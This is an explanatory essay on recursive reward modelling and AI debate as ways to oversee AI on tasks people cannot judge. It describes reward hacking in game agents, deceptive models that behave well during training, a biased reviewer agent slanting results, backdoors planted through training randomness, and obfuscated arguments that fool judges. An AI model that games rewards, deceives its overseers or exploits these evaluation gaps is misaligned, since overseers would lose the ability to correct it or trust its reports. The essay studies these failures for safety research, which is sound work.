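# Building a hierarchy of AI evaluators for recursive reward modelling

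## Reward modelling and the idea of applying it recursively

Recursive reward modelling is a method for training a series of AI agents in which each trained agent helps people judge the work of the next, more capable one. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them from the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) as a way to train agents on work that people cannot judge unaided. They offered it as a research direction and cautioned that it was not sure to succeed. It is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work their supervisors cannot judge directly. Hase, in the lecture slides *Scalable Reward Learning*, summarises this aim as improving "our evaluation ability". Every step of the recursion uses ordinary reward modelling.

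### Learning a reward from human judgements

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function turns the result into a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. A computer game has a score that can serve as the reward, but tasks like answering email or running a business have none, and a makeshift score can go badly wrong. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), a podcast interview, Leike recalled a boat-racing agent that OpenAI had trained on the game's points. The agent earned points by passing over buoys, and it found a lagoon where the buoys kept reappearing, so it circled there instead of finishing the race.

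Reward modelling replaces a hand-written score with a learned one. People compare or rate samples of the agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning then trains the agent on the reward model's scores. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models as "proxies of the desired objectives". The agent gets better at whatever this proxy scores highly, whether or not the score is right.

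Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this works with deep neural networks at a modest cost in human time. Their raters watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A neural network then learned to predict the choices. It assigns a reward to each moment of a clip, and the totals for the two clips, R1 and R2, determine how likely a rater is to choose the first:

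P(rater prefers clip 1) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point for the first clip gives about 73%. Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious. The agent learned from the reward model while the reward model was still learning from the raters, who kept receiving clips of the agent's latest behaviour.

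People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function. People could judge the robot's attempts without knowing how to do a backflip, because they only had to recognise one.

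The same experiments exposed two weaknesses. When the researchers gathered all the feedback at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept up the same volley indefinitely. Leike described a similar case in the Future of Life Institute interview, in which an agent playing the Atari game Hero fired at a spider from close range and then turned so that the shot missed. The reward model scored the move as though the spider were about to die. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the evaluation instead of doing the task as intended. The remedy in both cases was to keep a person in the loop, who could see that the spider was still alive and correct the reward model.

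That remedy depends on raters being able to judge the agent's behaviour. The other weakness appeared in the game Qbert, where perhaps they could not. The agent failed to beat the first level when it learned from real human feedback, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were confusing and hard to evaluate.

The procedure carried over to language models, with people comparing pieces of text instead of clips. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike wrote that one GPT-3-sized model used about 50,000 human comparisons, and that people could have labelled all of the roughly 300,000 training episodes by hand. Trained reward models remain central to reinforcement learning for language models, alongside rewards computed by fixed rules, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), and developers typically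 build them from pretrained language models. *OpenReward* (2025) distinguishes scalar reward models, which output a number, from generative ones, also known as LLM judges, which write out an assessment that a person can read and dispute.

### When people cannot judge the output

Leike and colleagues list several reasons why a person may be unable to evaluate an outcome. The domain may be very technical, like machine code; highly complex, like a corporate computer network or a folded protein; or very high-dimensional, like the internal activations of a neural network. The effects may be delayed, like those of introducing a new gene into an existing ecosystem. The domain may also be unfamiliar to humans.

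In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call such tasks "beyond human scale" and give economic policy as an example. An agent could be trained on economic growth measured several years later, but it would learn very slowly from such late feedback. In practice, they write, people use a short-term proxy that correlates with what they want. An agent that maximises users' reported satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. More human feedback would not fix this, because the human judgements are themselves the flawed proxy.

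Leike and colleagues base their solution on the assumption that, for many tasks people care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They count evaluation as easier if, for example, it takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights. They note that judging an answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as answering it, but they expect evaluation to be easier if the user also asks for an explanation. If the assumption holds, evaluating a hard task is itself a somewhat easier task, and people can train an agent to help with it.

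### The recursive procedure

In step 1, people train agent A(1) by ordinary reward modelling, on a task they can judge without help. In step k, agent A(k-1) helps the user evaluate agent A(k)'s outcomes, and the user's feedback trains a reward model for A(k). A higher number means a more capable agent. An evaluator is any person or model whose judgement, or help with a judgement, contributes to an agent's training signal, and all the evaluators together form the hierarchy.

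Leike and colleagues mention four kinds of evaluation assistance. The assistant can supply relevant background information, summarise large amounts of data, interpret the internals of the agent under evaluation, or solve sub-problems that the user has split off. In every case, its task differs from that of the agent it helps to judge. People train A(k-1) to help evaluate A(k), not to attempt the same task as a weaker version of it, and they must be able to judge how well it helps.

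Their main example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. To reward it properly, the user would have to read and assess every draft in full. Assistants can instead summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each task covers one aspect of the book, requires writing far less text than a novel and is something most educated people could do, so the assistants can also be trained with reward modelling. In slides for a talk, Leike (2019) similarly presented the evaluation of a research paper as a checklist of whether the paper is well written and novel and whether its experiments and proofs are correct.

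In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike described something closer to a tree than the chain the notation suggests, with one agent per level. Suppose an agent designs a computer chip and outputs a plan too complicated for even an expert to follow. The expert still knows what matters in a chip, such as its speed and thermal properties. Each criterion gets its own helper agent, which might produce a document on how hot the chip would run. If that document is also hard to judge, the expert breaks its evaluation down again, and so on until a person can judge every remaining task directly. People train the agents for the lowest tasks first, and once they are happy with those, they train the level above.

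Running this tree every time the chip designer produces something would take too many resources. Instead, a single reward model learns to predict the verdict that the people and helpers in the tree would reach, and its scores are used to train the designer. The human judgements at the bottom therefore affect the top agent only through several intermediate steps.

Leike and colleagues also draw an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. In plain reward modelling, the agent likewise proposes a behaviour x and the user checks whether it passes a test φ. In logical notation the task is ∃x φ(x), "there is an x that passes". Adding one assistant turns it into ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), where A(2) has to find an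 x that passes whatever response y A(1) gives. One can think of x as a plan and y as an objection to it. Each further level adds another alternation of "there is" and "for all", and statements with a finite number of alternations cover basically all the formal mathematics anyone cares about. Leike and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could reach a very wide range of tasks. The analogy is loose because the logic assumes the best possible x and y at each level, and training guarantees neither.

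Recursive reward modelling differs from two related proposals, iterated amplification and debate. In iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues introduced the same year, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the results into a full answer. The next model then learns to imitate that answer. Leike and colleagues class their own method as a variant that replaces this imitation with reward modelling. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes debate as a setup in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and the one that convinces the human judge gets the reward.

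### What the proposal leaves to the builder

In December 2019, a year after the proposal, Leike told the Future of Life Institute that the recursive part was "only in the idea stage". A suitable test task had to be too hard for people to evaluate directly but easy enough for the systems of the day, and few tasks met both conditions. He could imagine an artificial test in chess, where a helper colours the threatened squares so that an amateur can see whether the position is checkmate, but he doubted that researchers would learn much from it. The 2018 proposal therefore had no worked example, and anyone who wants to build the hierarchy has to answer at least six questions.

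- What to ask each evaluator. Leike and colleagues want the breakdown of an evaluation to be exhaustive, because the next agent may do anything at all with an aspect that nobody assesses. Leike expected human experts to write the breakdown by hand for hierarchies three or five levels deep. Beyond that depth one agent might propose a breakdown and another look for omissions.

- Who combines the answers. In the chip example a person reads all the helpers' outputs and turns them into feedback. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, points out that in amplification schemes a model can stand in for the person part of the time, for instance whenever it is confident.

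- Whether to train the agents in sequence or together. Sequential training is easier to think about, but joint training gives each agent practice on the kind of work it will really meet. The agents may also be copies of one model or, as Hubinger notes, entirely different models.

- How large each step may be. The evaluator's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent it helps to judge. The authors do not say by how much.

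- What the base is, meaning whatever the first evaluator learns from and answers to. Leike wanted a bottom level where a person can simply look and give feedback, though a reward model must already interpret feedback to some degree before it can learn from more of it.

- When people may stop checking. The user hands over more of the evaluation as trust in the automated systems grows. Leike and colleagues name testing, interpretability and formal verification among the ways to earn that trust, and the bar they set is a comparative one: confidence that the new systems are more aligned than the current ones.

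Researchers hold four positions on how to settle these matters. Leike and colleagues hold that each agent can help train its successor, and they argue for alignment by induction over the levels. Others would train the evaluators as opponents in a debate. A third group thinks a short hierarchy is enough if its builders test the evaluators against known answers, while sceptics doubt that anyone can certify a stack of evaluators, however it is arranged. The disagreement depends on whether assistance makes evaluation easier at every level, what the first evaluators are based on, whether errors grow as builders add levels, and whether evaluators fail independently of the agents they judge.

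## The view that each agent can help train its successor

The case for letting each agent help train its successor has the form of a proof by induction. Such a proof shows that a statement holds for the number 1 and that whenever it holds for one number it also holds for the next, so it holds for all of them. Leike and colleagues suggest that people could come to trust a hierarchy of agents in the same way. They would first establish that the first agent, A(1), is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its user intends, and then that a person helped by an aligned A(k-1) can train an aligned A(k). Alignment would carry over from A(1) to A(2) and so on, up to agents whose work no person could judge alone.

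If this works, people only have to get from one system to a somewhat better one, using the same method each time, and never have to supervise a vastly more capable system directly.

### What the induction assumes

Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that a model can learn what its user wants and that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. The argument also depends on other assumptions. Its premises, collected from the 2018 proposal and Leike's later interviews and talks, are as follows.

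1. A reward model can learn people's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues think this plausible because most humans learn to read each other's intentions, and because machine learning has coped with other concepts that nobody can define, such as what makes a cat look different from a dog.
2. Plain reward modelling produces an aligned A(1) when people can judge the work unaided. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that if the single step fails, there is no hope of building a tree out of it.
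3. An agent with a good reward model learns to do what the reward model favours. It may not, for instance because it explores too little or because training stalls early. Leike and colleagues call this the reward-result gap.
4. Evaluation stays easier than production at every level, so that A(k-1) always has a simpler and narrower task than A(k).
5. The person and A(k-1) together assess everything that matters in A(k)'s work.
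6. Errors stay bounded as the number of levels grows, which Leike and colleagues list as an open question.
7. People can tell which level a task belongs to. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a workshop talk, worried that an agent might be better at this than its supervisors. It could recognise a level-four task in the middle of level-three training and do whatever it liked, since nobody could judge the result. He did not know how to prevent this.

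Mathematical induction works with properties that a number either has or lacks, but alignment here is a matter of degree. An A(2) that is slightly less aligned than A(1) may still be good enough, but a small loss at every step could leave A(10) far below an acceptable level of alignment. The argument therefore needs a bound on the total error across all steps, not just on the error of one step.

Leike has defended the fourth premise at the greatest length. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he points out that spectators can follow a match they could never play in, and that buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. His most detailed example is academic review. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, and that four reviews of it take about 12 hours in total. Review committees still agree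 on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% of decisions to accept the papers they rate highest. These figures measure agreement, not correctness, and because the conference rejects most submissions, two committees would agree fairly often by chance. But they do suggest that evaluators can get some real information about work that took far longer to produce than to evaluate.

Leike also gives exceptions. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is one's signature. Buyers cannot check what a nutritional supplement contains without laboratory equipment, and low-quality products often flood that market. He became more confident that assistance would help after an experiment in which model-written criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries, although OpenAI, where he worked at the time, acknowledged that people find such summaries easy to judge even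 without help.

Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the tasks as getting easier at each level of the recursion. Judging a piece of work is easier than producing it, helping someone judge it is easier again, and so judging that help is easier still. If each step down the hierarchy does make the task easier, then at some depth a person can do it alone.

### What the analogy with logic shows

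In the comparison with logical formulas, a single agent corresponds to ∃x φ(x), and the user checks the x that the agent found. With two agents, A(2) proposes a plan x and A(1) names the largest weakness y it can find in x. The user decides whether y is really a weakness and how serious it is, then judges the plan with that in mind. One sitting therefore produces a verdict on the weakness, which trains A(1), and a verdict on the plan, which trains A(2). If the verdict on the plan is a simple pass or fail, A(2) succeeds when φ(x, y) is true and A(1) succeeds when it is false.

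A(1) looks for a plan's worst weakness instead of checking every possible one. If the plan survives that weakness, it survives the others too, which justifies the "for all" in ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). If A(1) searches badly, the "for all" is no longer justified, and a plan with a fatal flaw can pass.

Adding a third agent gives the formula ∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z). A(3) proposes a plan x, A(2) raises an objection y, and A(1) looks for a reply z that shows the objection is mistaken. The plan passes if every objection has an answer. In his 2023 talk, Leike described alignment research in these terms. At level two, people can supervise the production of research that has no flaw they could confirm if someone pointed it out. At level three, they can supervise research that no sound objection refutes, but they need an assistant to tell whether an objection is sound.

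In recursive reward modelling, one agent answers a question by any method, and people break down only the evaluation of its answer. Iterated amplification instead breaks down the task itself. Given the question "what is 1+2+3+4?", it would have one copy of a model add 1 and 2, another add 3 and 4, and a person combine the results. That procedure doesn't include a search for objections, so it has no obvious "for all" in it.

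The link to NP concerns the one-agent formula. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, checking is easier than solving for a large family of problems, and Leike and colleagues count this in favour of their assumption. Adding quantifiers gives higher levels of what is called the polynomial hierarchy. Its second level contains the problems whose solutions can be checked quickly with access to a perfect solver for NP problems, much as a user at level two has access to an assistant.

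None of this shows that judging a research paper is easier than writing one. The theory deals with formal problems in which φ always returns the right verdict, whereas a human judge sometimes approves bad work. Some claims are also harder to check than others. A person can confirm a bug in a program once an assistant points to it, but there is usually no comparably short proof that the program has no bugs. Leike concedes that the person "might not find all the problems" even with help. If the assistant finds no bugs, that is reassuring only to the extent that the assistant is good at finding them.

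The analogy also implies a limit on what the method can cover. Some problems that computers can solve lie outside the whole polynomial hierarchy, and Leike thought it very plausible that many real tasks lie outside any such hierarchy of evaluators. He hoped that research within the method's reach would find ways to align systems on the tasks beyond it, just as people can prove theorems about a class of problems without solving each one. Hubinger puts the formal reach of recursive reward modelling lower, at NP, whereas researchers have proved that one form of debate reaches NEXP, a much larger class whose solutions may take exponential time to check. He adds that the difference may hardly matter in practice, because the proof assumes arbitrarily strong debaters, which no training run produces.

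Some correct work will be impossible to defend to a judge. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* gives the example of an agent that writes a program which works only if a certain number is prime. The agent has a reliable "intuition" that the number is prime but can offer no evidence. The assistant points out that the evidence is missing, and the person rejects the program. Rejecting unsupported work is safe but wasteful, because the person rejects the program whether the intuition is right or the agent is trying to slip in a bug. Leike accepts this waste for alignment research because a system that does such research does not have to compete in a market.

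### A hierarchy of three agents

Leike and colleagues sketch a two-agent hierarchy for research, in which one agent runs experiments and writes a paper and another reviews it. Adding a third agent to check the review makes it clearer how the levels fit together. Suppose A(3) reports in its paper that a new training method makes image classifiers more accurate. A(2) objects in its review that some of the test images were also in the training data, which would inflate the result. A(1) then has to find out whether this is true.

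| Agent | Its task | What the person sees | What the person's verdict trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A(1), the checker | Find evidence for or against each claim in a review | One claim and A(1)'s evidence, such as pairs of matching images from the two data sets | The reward model for A(1) |
| A(2), the reviewer | List the flaws in a paper and say how serious each one is | The review, with A(1)'s evidence beside each claim | The reward model for A(2) |
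| A(3), the author | Run experiments and write a paper | The paper and A(2)'s review, with A(1) available to check the review | The reward model for A(3) |

People first train A(1), the agent at the bottom of the hierarchy, using reviews that human researchers have already written. They compare two of its reports on the same claim and choose the one with better evidence. Almost anyone can judge the evidence at this level, such as whether two photographs match.

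They then train A(2). A(1) has already searched through a million images, so the person only has to decide whether the objection holds and how much it weakens the paper's conclusion. The person gives a low rating to a review full of objections for which A(1) finds no support. A review that misses a serious flaw should also get a low rating, but the person will notice the omission only if something else reveals it.

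For A(3), the person reads the paper and its review, then rates the paper. The person may also ask A(1) to check the review, but does not have to do so every time. Leike imagined rechecking an assistant with a certain probability, which saves labour and still gives the assistant a reason to be accurate every time.

The three verdicts must stay separate. A(2) should get a high reward for an accurate review of a bad paper. If its reward depended on the paper's rating instead, it would learn to praise whatever A(3) wrote. The dependencies also have to run in one direction. Leike wanted the breakdown to be acyclic, meaning that no evaluation may depend, even indirectly, on its own result. His own three-level example was a code base, an assistant that finds bugs in it, and a second assistant that finds mistakes in the complicated test case needed to prove that a bug exists.

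### Covering every aspect of the work

The breakdown of an evaluation has to be exhaustive because training can worsen whatever the breakdown leaves out. Suppose A(2)'s review covers the paper's data, writing and novelty, but not whether the rival method got a fair trial. A(3) can then make its own method look better by running the rival badly. Training rewards this neglect, rather than leaving it to chance, because it improves the results that the review does cover.

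Leike and colleagues propose applying the method to its own weak point, with A(2) listing the aspects to assess and A(1) naming omissions. A person who would never have thought to ask about the rival method can probably see that it matters once A(1) mentions it. A(2) looks for a list that covers every aspect A(1) can name, apart from any the person judges unimportant. An aspect that neither agent names will still go unassessed.

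Leike and colleagues mention later real-world outcomes as a second source of feedback on the list. If other laboratories fail to reproduce papers that passed, something was missing from the review. This feedback can expose omissions that nobody thought of, but it is slow, and for some tasks it arrives after the harm has been done.

For other tasks, there may be no adequate list. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that recursive reward modelling is probably a poor fit for moral philosophy. People can assess whether a book on the subject is novel, interesting and intuitively sensible, but he did not know how to evaluate whether it improves the reader's values. That is what people would care about most, and it does not break down into anything easier to evaluate.

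### Training in sequence or together

In sequential training, people finish A(1), test it and freeze it before they start on A(2). This matches the induction closely, since each step begins with an agent that people have already tested. The drawback is that A(1) is trained on reviews by human researchers but must then check reviews by A(2), which may look different and will keep changing as A(2) learns.

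Frozen evaluators are also easy to exploit, as the Pong and Hero agents showed. In another Atari result, which Leike and colleagues reproduce, the score a frozen reward model gave an agent rose during training while the agent's actual game score plummeted.

Joint training eases both problems, because A(1) keeps receiving A(2)'s latest reviews and people can correct A(1) when A(2) finds a way to mislead it. But the induction becomes harder to apply, because A(1) keeps changing while A(2) learns from its help, and A(1) may no longer pass a test it passed last week. One would have to argue that the whole group stays aligned throughout training, which is a stronger claim than that each agent is aligned when its turn comes.

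If the agents are copies of one model, with the same parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the levels rank tasks by difficulty rather than models by capability. The helper is then about as capable as the agent whose work it helps to judge, which is a practical advantage. Leike's later argument that assisted humans have an advantage over "similarly smart AI generators" fits this arrangement better than one in which every evaluator is weaker than the agent it evaluates. The drawback is that a helper with the same parameters as the agent may overlook the same mistakes.

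### The comparison with a company

Leike and colleagues compare the hierarchy to a company in which each manager only has to evaluate the people who report to them, with help from other teams, and raises or lowers their salaries based on the evaluation. The managers are in turn judged by how well their teams perform, and so on up to the chief executive. The user helps at every level by teaching employees their jobs, teaching managers how to evaluate, and giving the chief executive instructions. A company like this can solve problems that no single person could solve, or even evaluate in a short time.

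The comparison makes it plausible that layered evaluation can work, since people rely on it every day, but it gives less reason to expect that tall hierarchies will. Leike said in 2023 that people evaluate less well at higher levels, and that this is partly why institutions so often fail to serve their intended purpose. He doubted, for instance, that anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies are good. Leike and colleagues also apply the comparison only if every employee is very competent. In a real company, even a very competent manager may use the evaluations to get ahead in ways that harm the company.

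### Where the recursion leads in the limit

In a 2020 analysis, Hubinger asks what recursive reward modelling would produce if training were perfect and people could repeat it without end. He treats the agents as successive versions of one model, each trained on the verdicts of a person who can consult the version before it. Tracing these versions back from the last one gives an infinite tree. The model at the top maximises a reward learned from a person who consults a second model, which maximises a reward learned from another person, who consults a third model, and so on.

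If iterated amplification uses pure imitation, the corresponding tree contains only humans who consult other humans. They might not reach good answers together, but one can reason about what they would do, and the designers have some control over who they are and how they work. In the tree for recursive reward modelling, every person depends on a model produced by a great deal of optimisation. Hubinger finds it difficult to picture clearly what such a tree would do, and he calls its alignment "a very open question".

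Hubinger's main worry is deception, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other aim. Reward modelling might be more likely than imitation to produce such models. It might also remove one way to rule them out, which is to verify that a model is myopic, meaning that it chooses its output by a fixed standard without considering what the output will lead to. With imitation, one could in principle verify this for every step a model takes. Recursive reward modelling rewards an agent for the outcome of a whole attempt at a task, so the agent has to look ahead within the attempt. One could then verify only that it does not aim at anything beyond the attempt, which Hubinger expects to be harder.

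If that check fails too, the models in the tree might each place some value on the final output and "jockey for control of the tree". In the research example, a reviewer that prefers certain conclusions could be slightly too lenient with papers that reach them. A(3) would learn to write more such papers, although the user never asked for them. Hubinger thinks this would make the system less useful as well as less safe.

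He regards some of the differences from imitation as advantages. The tree can consider ideas no human would have produced and can learn long-term strategies. Reward modelling might also produce models that are better at helping people inspect other models. In the version he analyses, people use this help during training to look for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour and train against it. Leike and colleagues had mentioned this only as an option.

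The best reply to Hubinger is that nobody has to build or trust the infinite tree. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wants people to judge each assistance task separately and then use that assistance to judge the higher-level task, so that every verdict can be traced back to human judgements. He would keep evaluating systems after deployment, so that a highly capable system always has some chance of being supervised. He also thinks fairly simple techniques could handle a model that has learned the wrong goal, as long as people have a reward function they can trust in the new situation. They could then see the model misbehave and retrain it.

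This is a reasonable answer to the lenient reviewer if the leniency shows in individual reviews, because a person with A(1)'s help would mark those reviews down and training would correct A(2). It is a weaker answer if each review is defensible and the slant appears only across thousands of them, because people judge reviews one at a time. Leike himself warns that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. A malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and an evaluator who had never heard of the trick would miss it. In his 2024 talk, Leike responded to such worries with what he called a bold claim, that if bad behaviour is easier to detect than to carry out, a monitor using its full abilities should catch an agent of similar size. This claim applies the fourth premise of the induction to the cases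 where it is most in doubt.

### A ladder with a modest goal

Leike later set a lower goal for recursive reward modelling than the 2018 proposal did. He says that it will not scale indefinitely, and that it only needs to scale until people can use it to supervise a large amount of alignment research done by AI. In episode 24 of the podcast AXRP, Leike told Filan (2023) that the first automated researchers would start by working out how to align the next version of themselves, rather than a superintelligence. That version would do the same for its own successor, and in this way, he said, you "bootstrap your way up".

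This is still an induction, but with a different step. In the 2018 version, A(k-1) helps a person judge A(k), and the training method stays the same. In the later version, each generation may invent a new method for the next one, and Leike hoped that formal verification might eventually play a part. This makes the later version more flexible, but also harder to check in advance, because nobody can examine the premises of a method that does not exist yet.

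In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been, but mostly because of progress with current models, whose outputs people can still read. His team had worked for much of 2025 on hard tasks without a clear-cut right answer, for which people would most need a hierarchy of AI evaluators, but had made little progress. His best guess was that reasoning does not help with the tasks of this kind for which they had reliable answers, so their techniques had nothing to add. He still thought that people could align an automated researcher at about the human level, because they would be experts in the work it produced. He called supervising systems well beyond that level "an unsolved problem".

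## The view that evaluators should be trained as opponents in a debate

When a reviewer misses a serious flaw, the person rating the review may never find out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving a second agent a reason to reveal such flaws. Two equally capable agents argue in a zero-sum game before a weaker human judge. This single game replaces a series of separately trained assistants.

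### How one game replaces many levels

Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues would train the agents by self-play, in which one model plays both sides and improves by trying to beat itself. A reward model again replaces most of the human verdicts. After training, the user can use an agent's opening answer without running the debate.

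Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate before Bob's reply would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. The debate ends when one agent has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind.

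The full case for an answer is a tree of every relevant point, every reply to each point, and so on, which is far too large to show to a person. A debate follows only one path through this tree. The judge can still learn something about the other branches from that path, because each agent makes the strongest reply it can find. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. Similarly, an amateur can watch two professionals play Go and see who won, even if they can't evaluate the moves.

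Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to some very large number. For a limit of about a million, Alice states the total and how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half and counts it the same way, and they continue. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If Alice's original total was right, Bob has no winning move.

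In recursive reward modelling, each of those 20 rounds would be a level with its own task, reward model and human verdicts, whereas debate needs only one verdict, at the end. The builder also doesn't have to break down the evaluation in advance, because Bob may attack any aspect of Alice's answer. An aspect goes unassessed only if neither agent identifies it, or if the agent that does predicts that the judge won't care.

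### What the complexity result assumes

Each extra statement adds a "there is" or a "for all" to the logical formula that Leike and colleagues also use for their levels. If the number of statements can grow as fast as some fixed power of the problem's size, the formulas cover PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains the entire polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a judge, limited to quick computations, who reaches the right answer in such a debate when both debaters play optimally.

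The theorem depends on optimal play, which may require unlimited computing power. Like the analogy for recursive reward modelling, it assumes a judge who never errs. The agents must also be able to show the judge evidence they cannot fake. The method for checking a long simulation fails if the simulation involves chance, because a dishonest agent can choose the random events that suit it. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy, and for real debates they rely on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

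The assumption of unlimited computing power is the most troublesome, because it applies to the honest agent as well. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest side might have to simulate exponentially many steps to win. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a moderate number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. However, the agents have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, so the judge loses much of the benefit of following a single path through the argument.

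### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. They fixed several problems, including one where a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement early on and later claim to have meant whatever suited the argument. They countered this with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that does not know how the debate continued. They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments.

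Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which have to be true. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being true, the argument has only about a 37% chance of being sound, yet almost any step the judge examines will be true. If exactly one step is false and neither agent knows which, the honest agent may be certain that the conclusion is wrong but can say only that each step has a small chance of being the false one. A judge who checks 100 steps at random will find the false step one time in ten.

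Rejecting every argument of this kind would not help, because some long arguments are correct. A dishonest agent can attack a correct 1,000-step argument by saying that it must contain an error. The judge then sees the same exchange as before, in which one agent calls the argument reliable and the other says it has a flaw but cannot locate it.

RSA-2048, for example, is too large to factor by known methods, although quick tests show that it isn't prime. A dishonest agent could claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest agent would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, who could see that finding a factor is much harder than checking the proof behind the quick test.

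Their experiments with physics questions are more worrying. For every question they had been studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string, they could construct an obfuscated argument that they saw no way to tell from an honest one. A debater builds one by repeatedly adding claims that sound relevant and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After enough repetitions, the false claims support almost any conclusion. Honest arguments were unwieldy too. Two had around 30 claims each when less than half written out, and the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a single claim to side with the honest debater.

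Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw or robust enough to survive a few flaws. If the builder has the resources to check a whole argument, the agents may as well write it out in full for a model trained to imitate a human checker, and debate would add little. They expected the problem to affect iterated amplification too. It should also affect recursive reward modelling, since an assistant that cannot find the flaw in a plan will report that it found none.

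### An opponent that only has to estimate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by giving the two agents different jobs. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true and never has to find a flaw.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in dispute is true.
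2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and the agents repeat steps 2 and 3 for it, with Bob's latest probability as the one in dispute.
5. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

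In each round after the opening one, Alice's reward is

w × s × (v − p)

Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and s is +1 if Alice called p too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. Given answers to the subclaims drawn at random from Bob's probabilities, v is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if false. In the last round, v is the human verdict. The weight w grows from round to round so that a late, well-founded correction outweighs earlier losses. Bob receives the negative of Alice's reward.

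Suppose Bob gives a program a 70% chance of being correct, and Alice says this is too low. She lists the tests the program would have to pass, and Bob's probabilities for those tests imply a 90% chance that it is correct. Bob has contradicted himself by 20 percentage points in the direction Alice predicted, and her average gain is proportional to this gap.

An obfuscated argument gains Alice very little, because Bob can in effect say that it contains an error without having to say where. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither agent knows which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten further subclaims in the next round, he is off by about one percentage point.

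But Bob could use the same tactic against honest arguments, by casting slight doubt on every subclaim until the conclusion looks unlikely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Bodies of evidence can be quite stable. In their example, two thirds of all studies found a drug effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. Long proofs are not stable, because every step must be true. A proof with ten steps has a ρ of 10, and each added step raises it.

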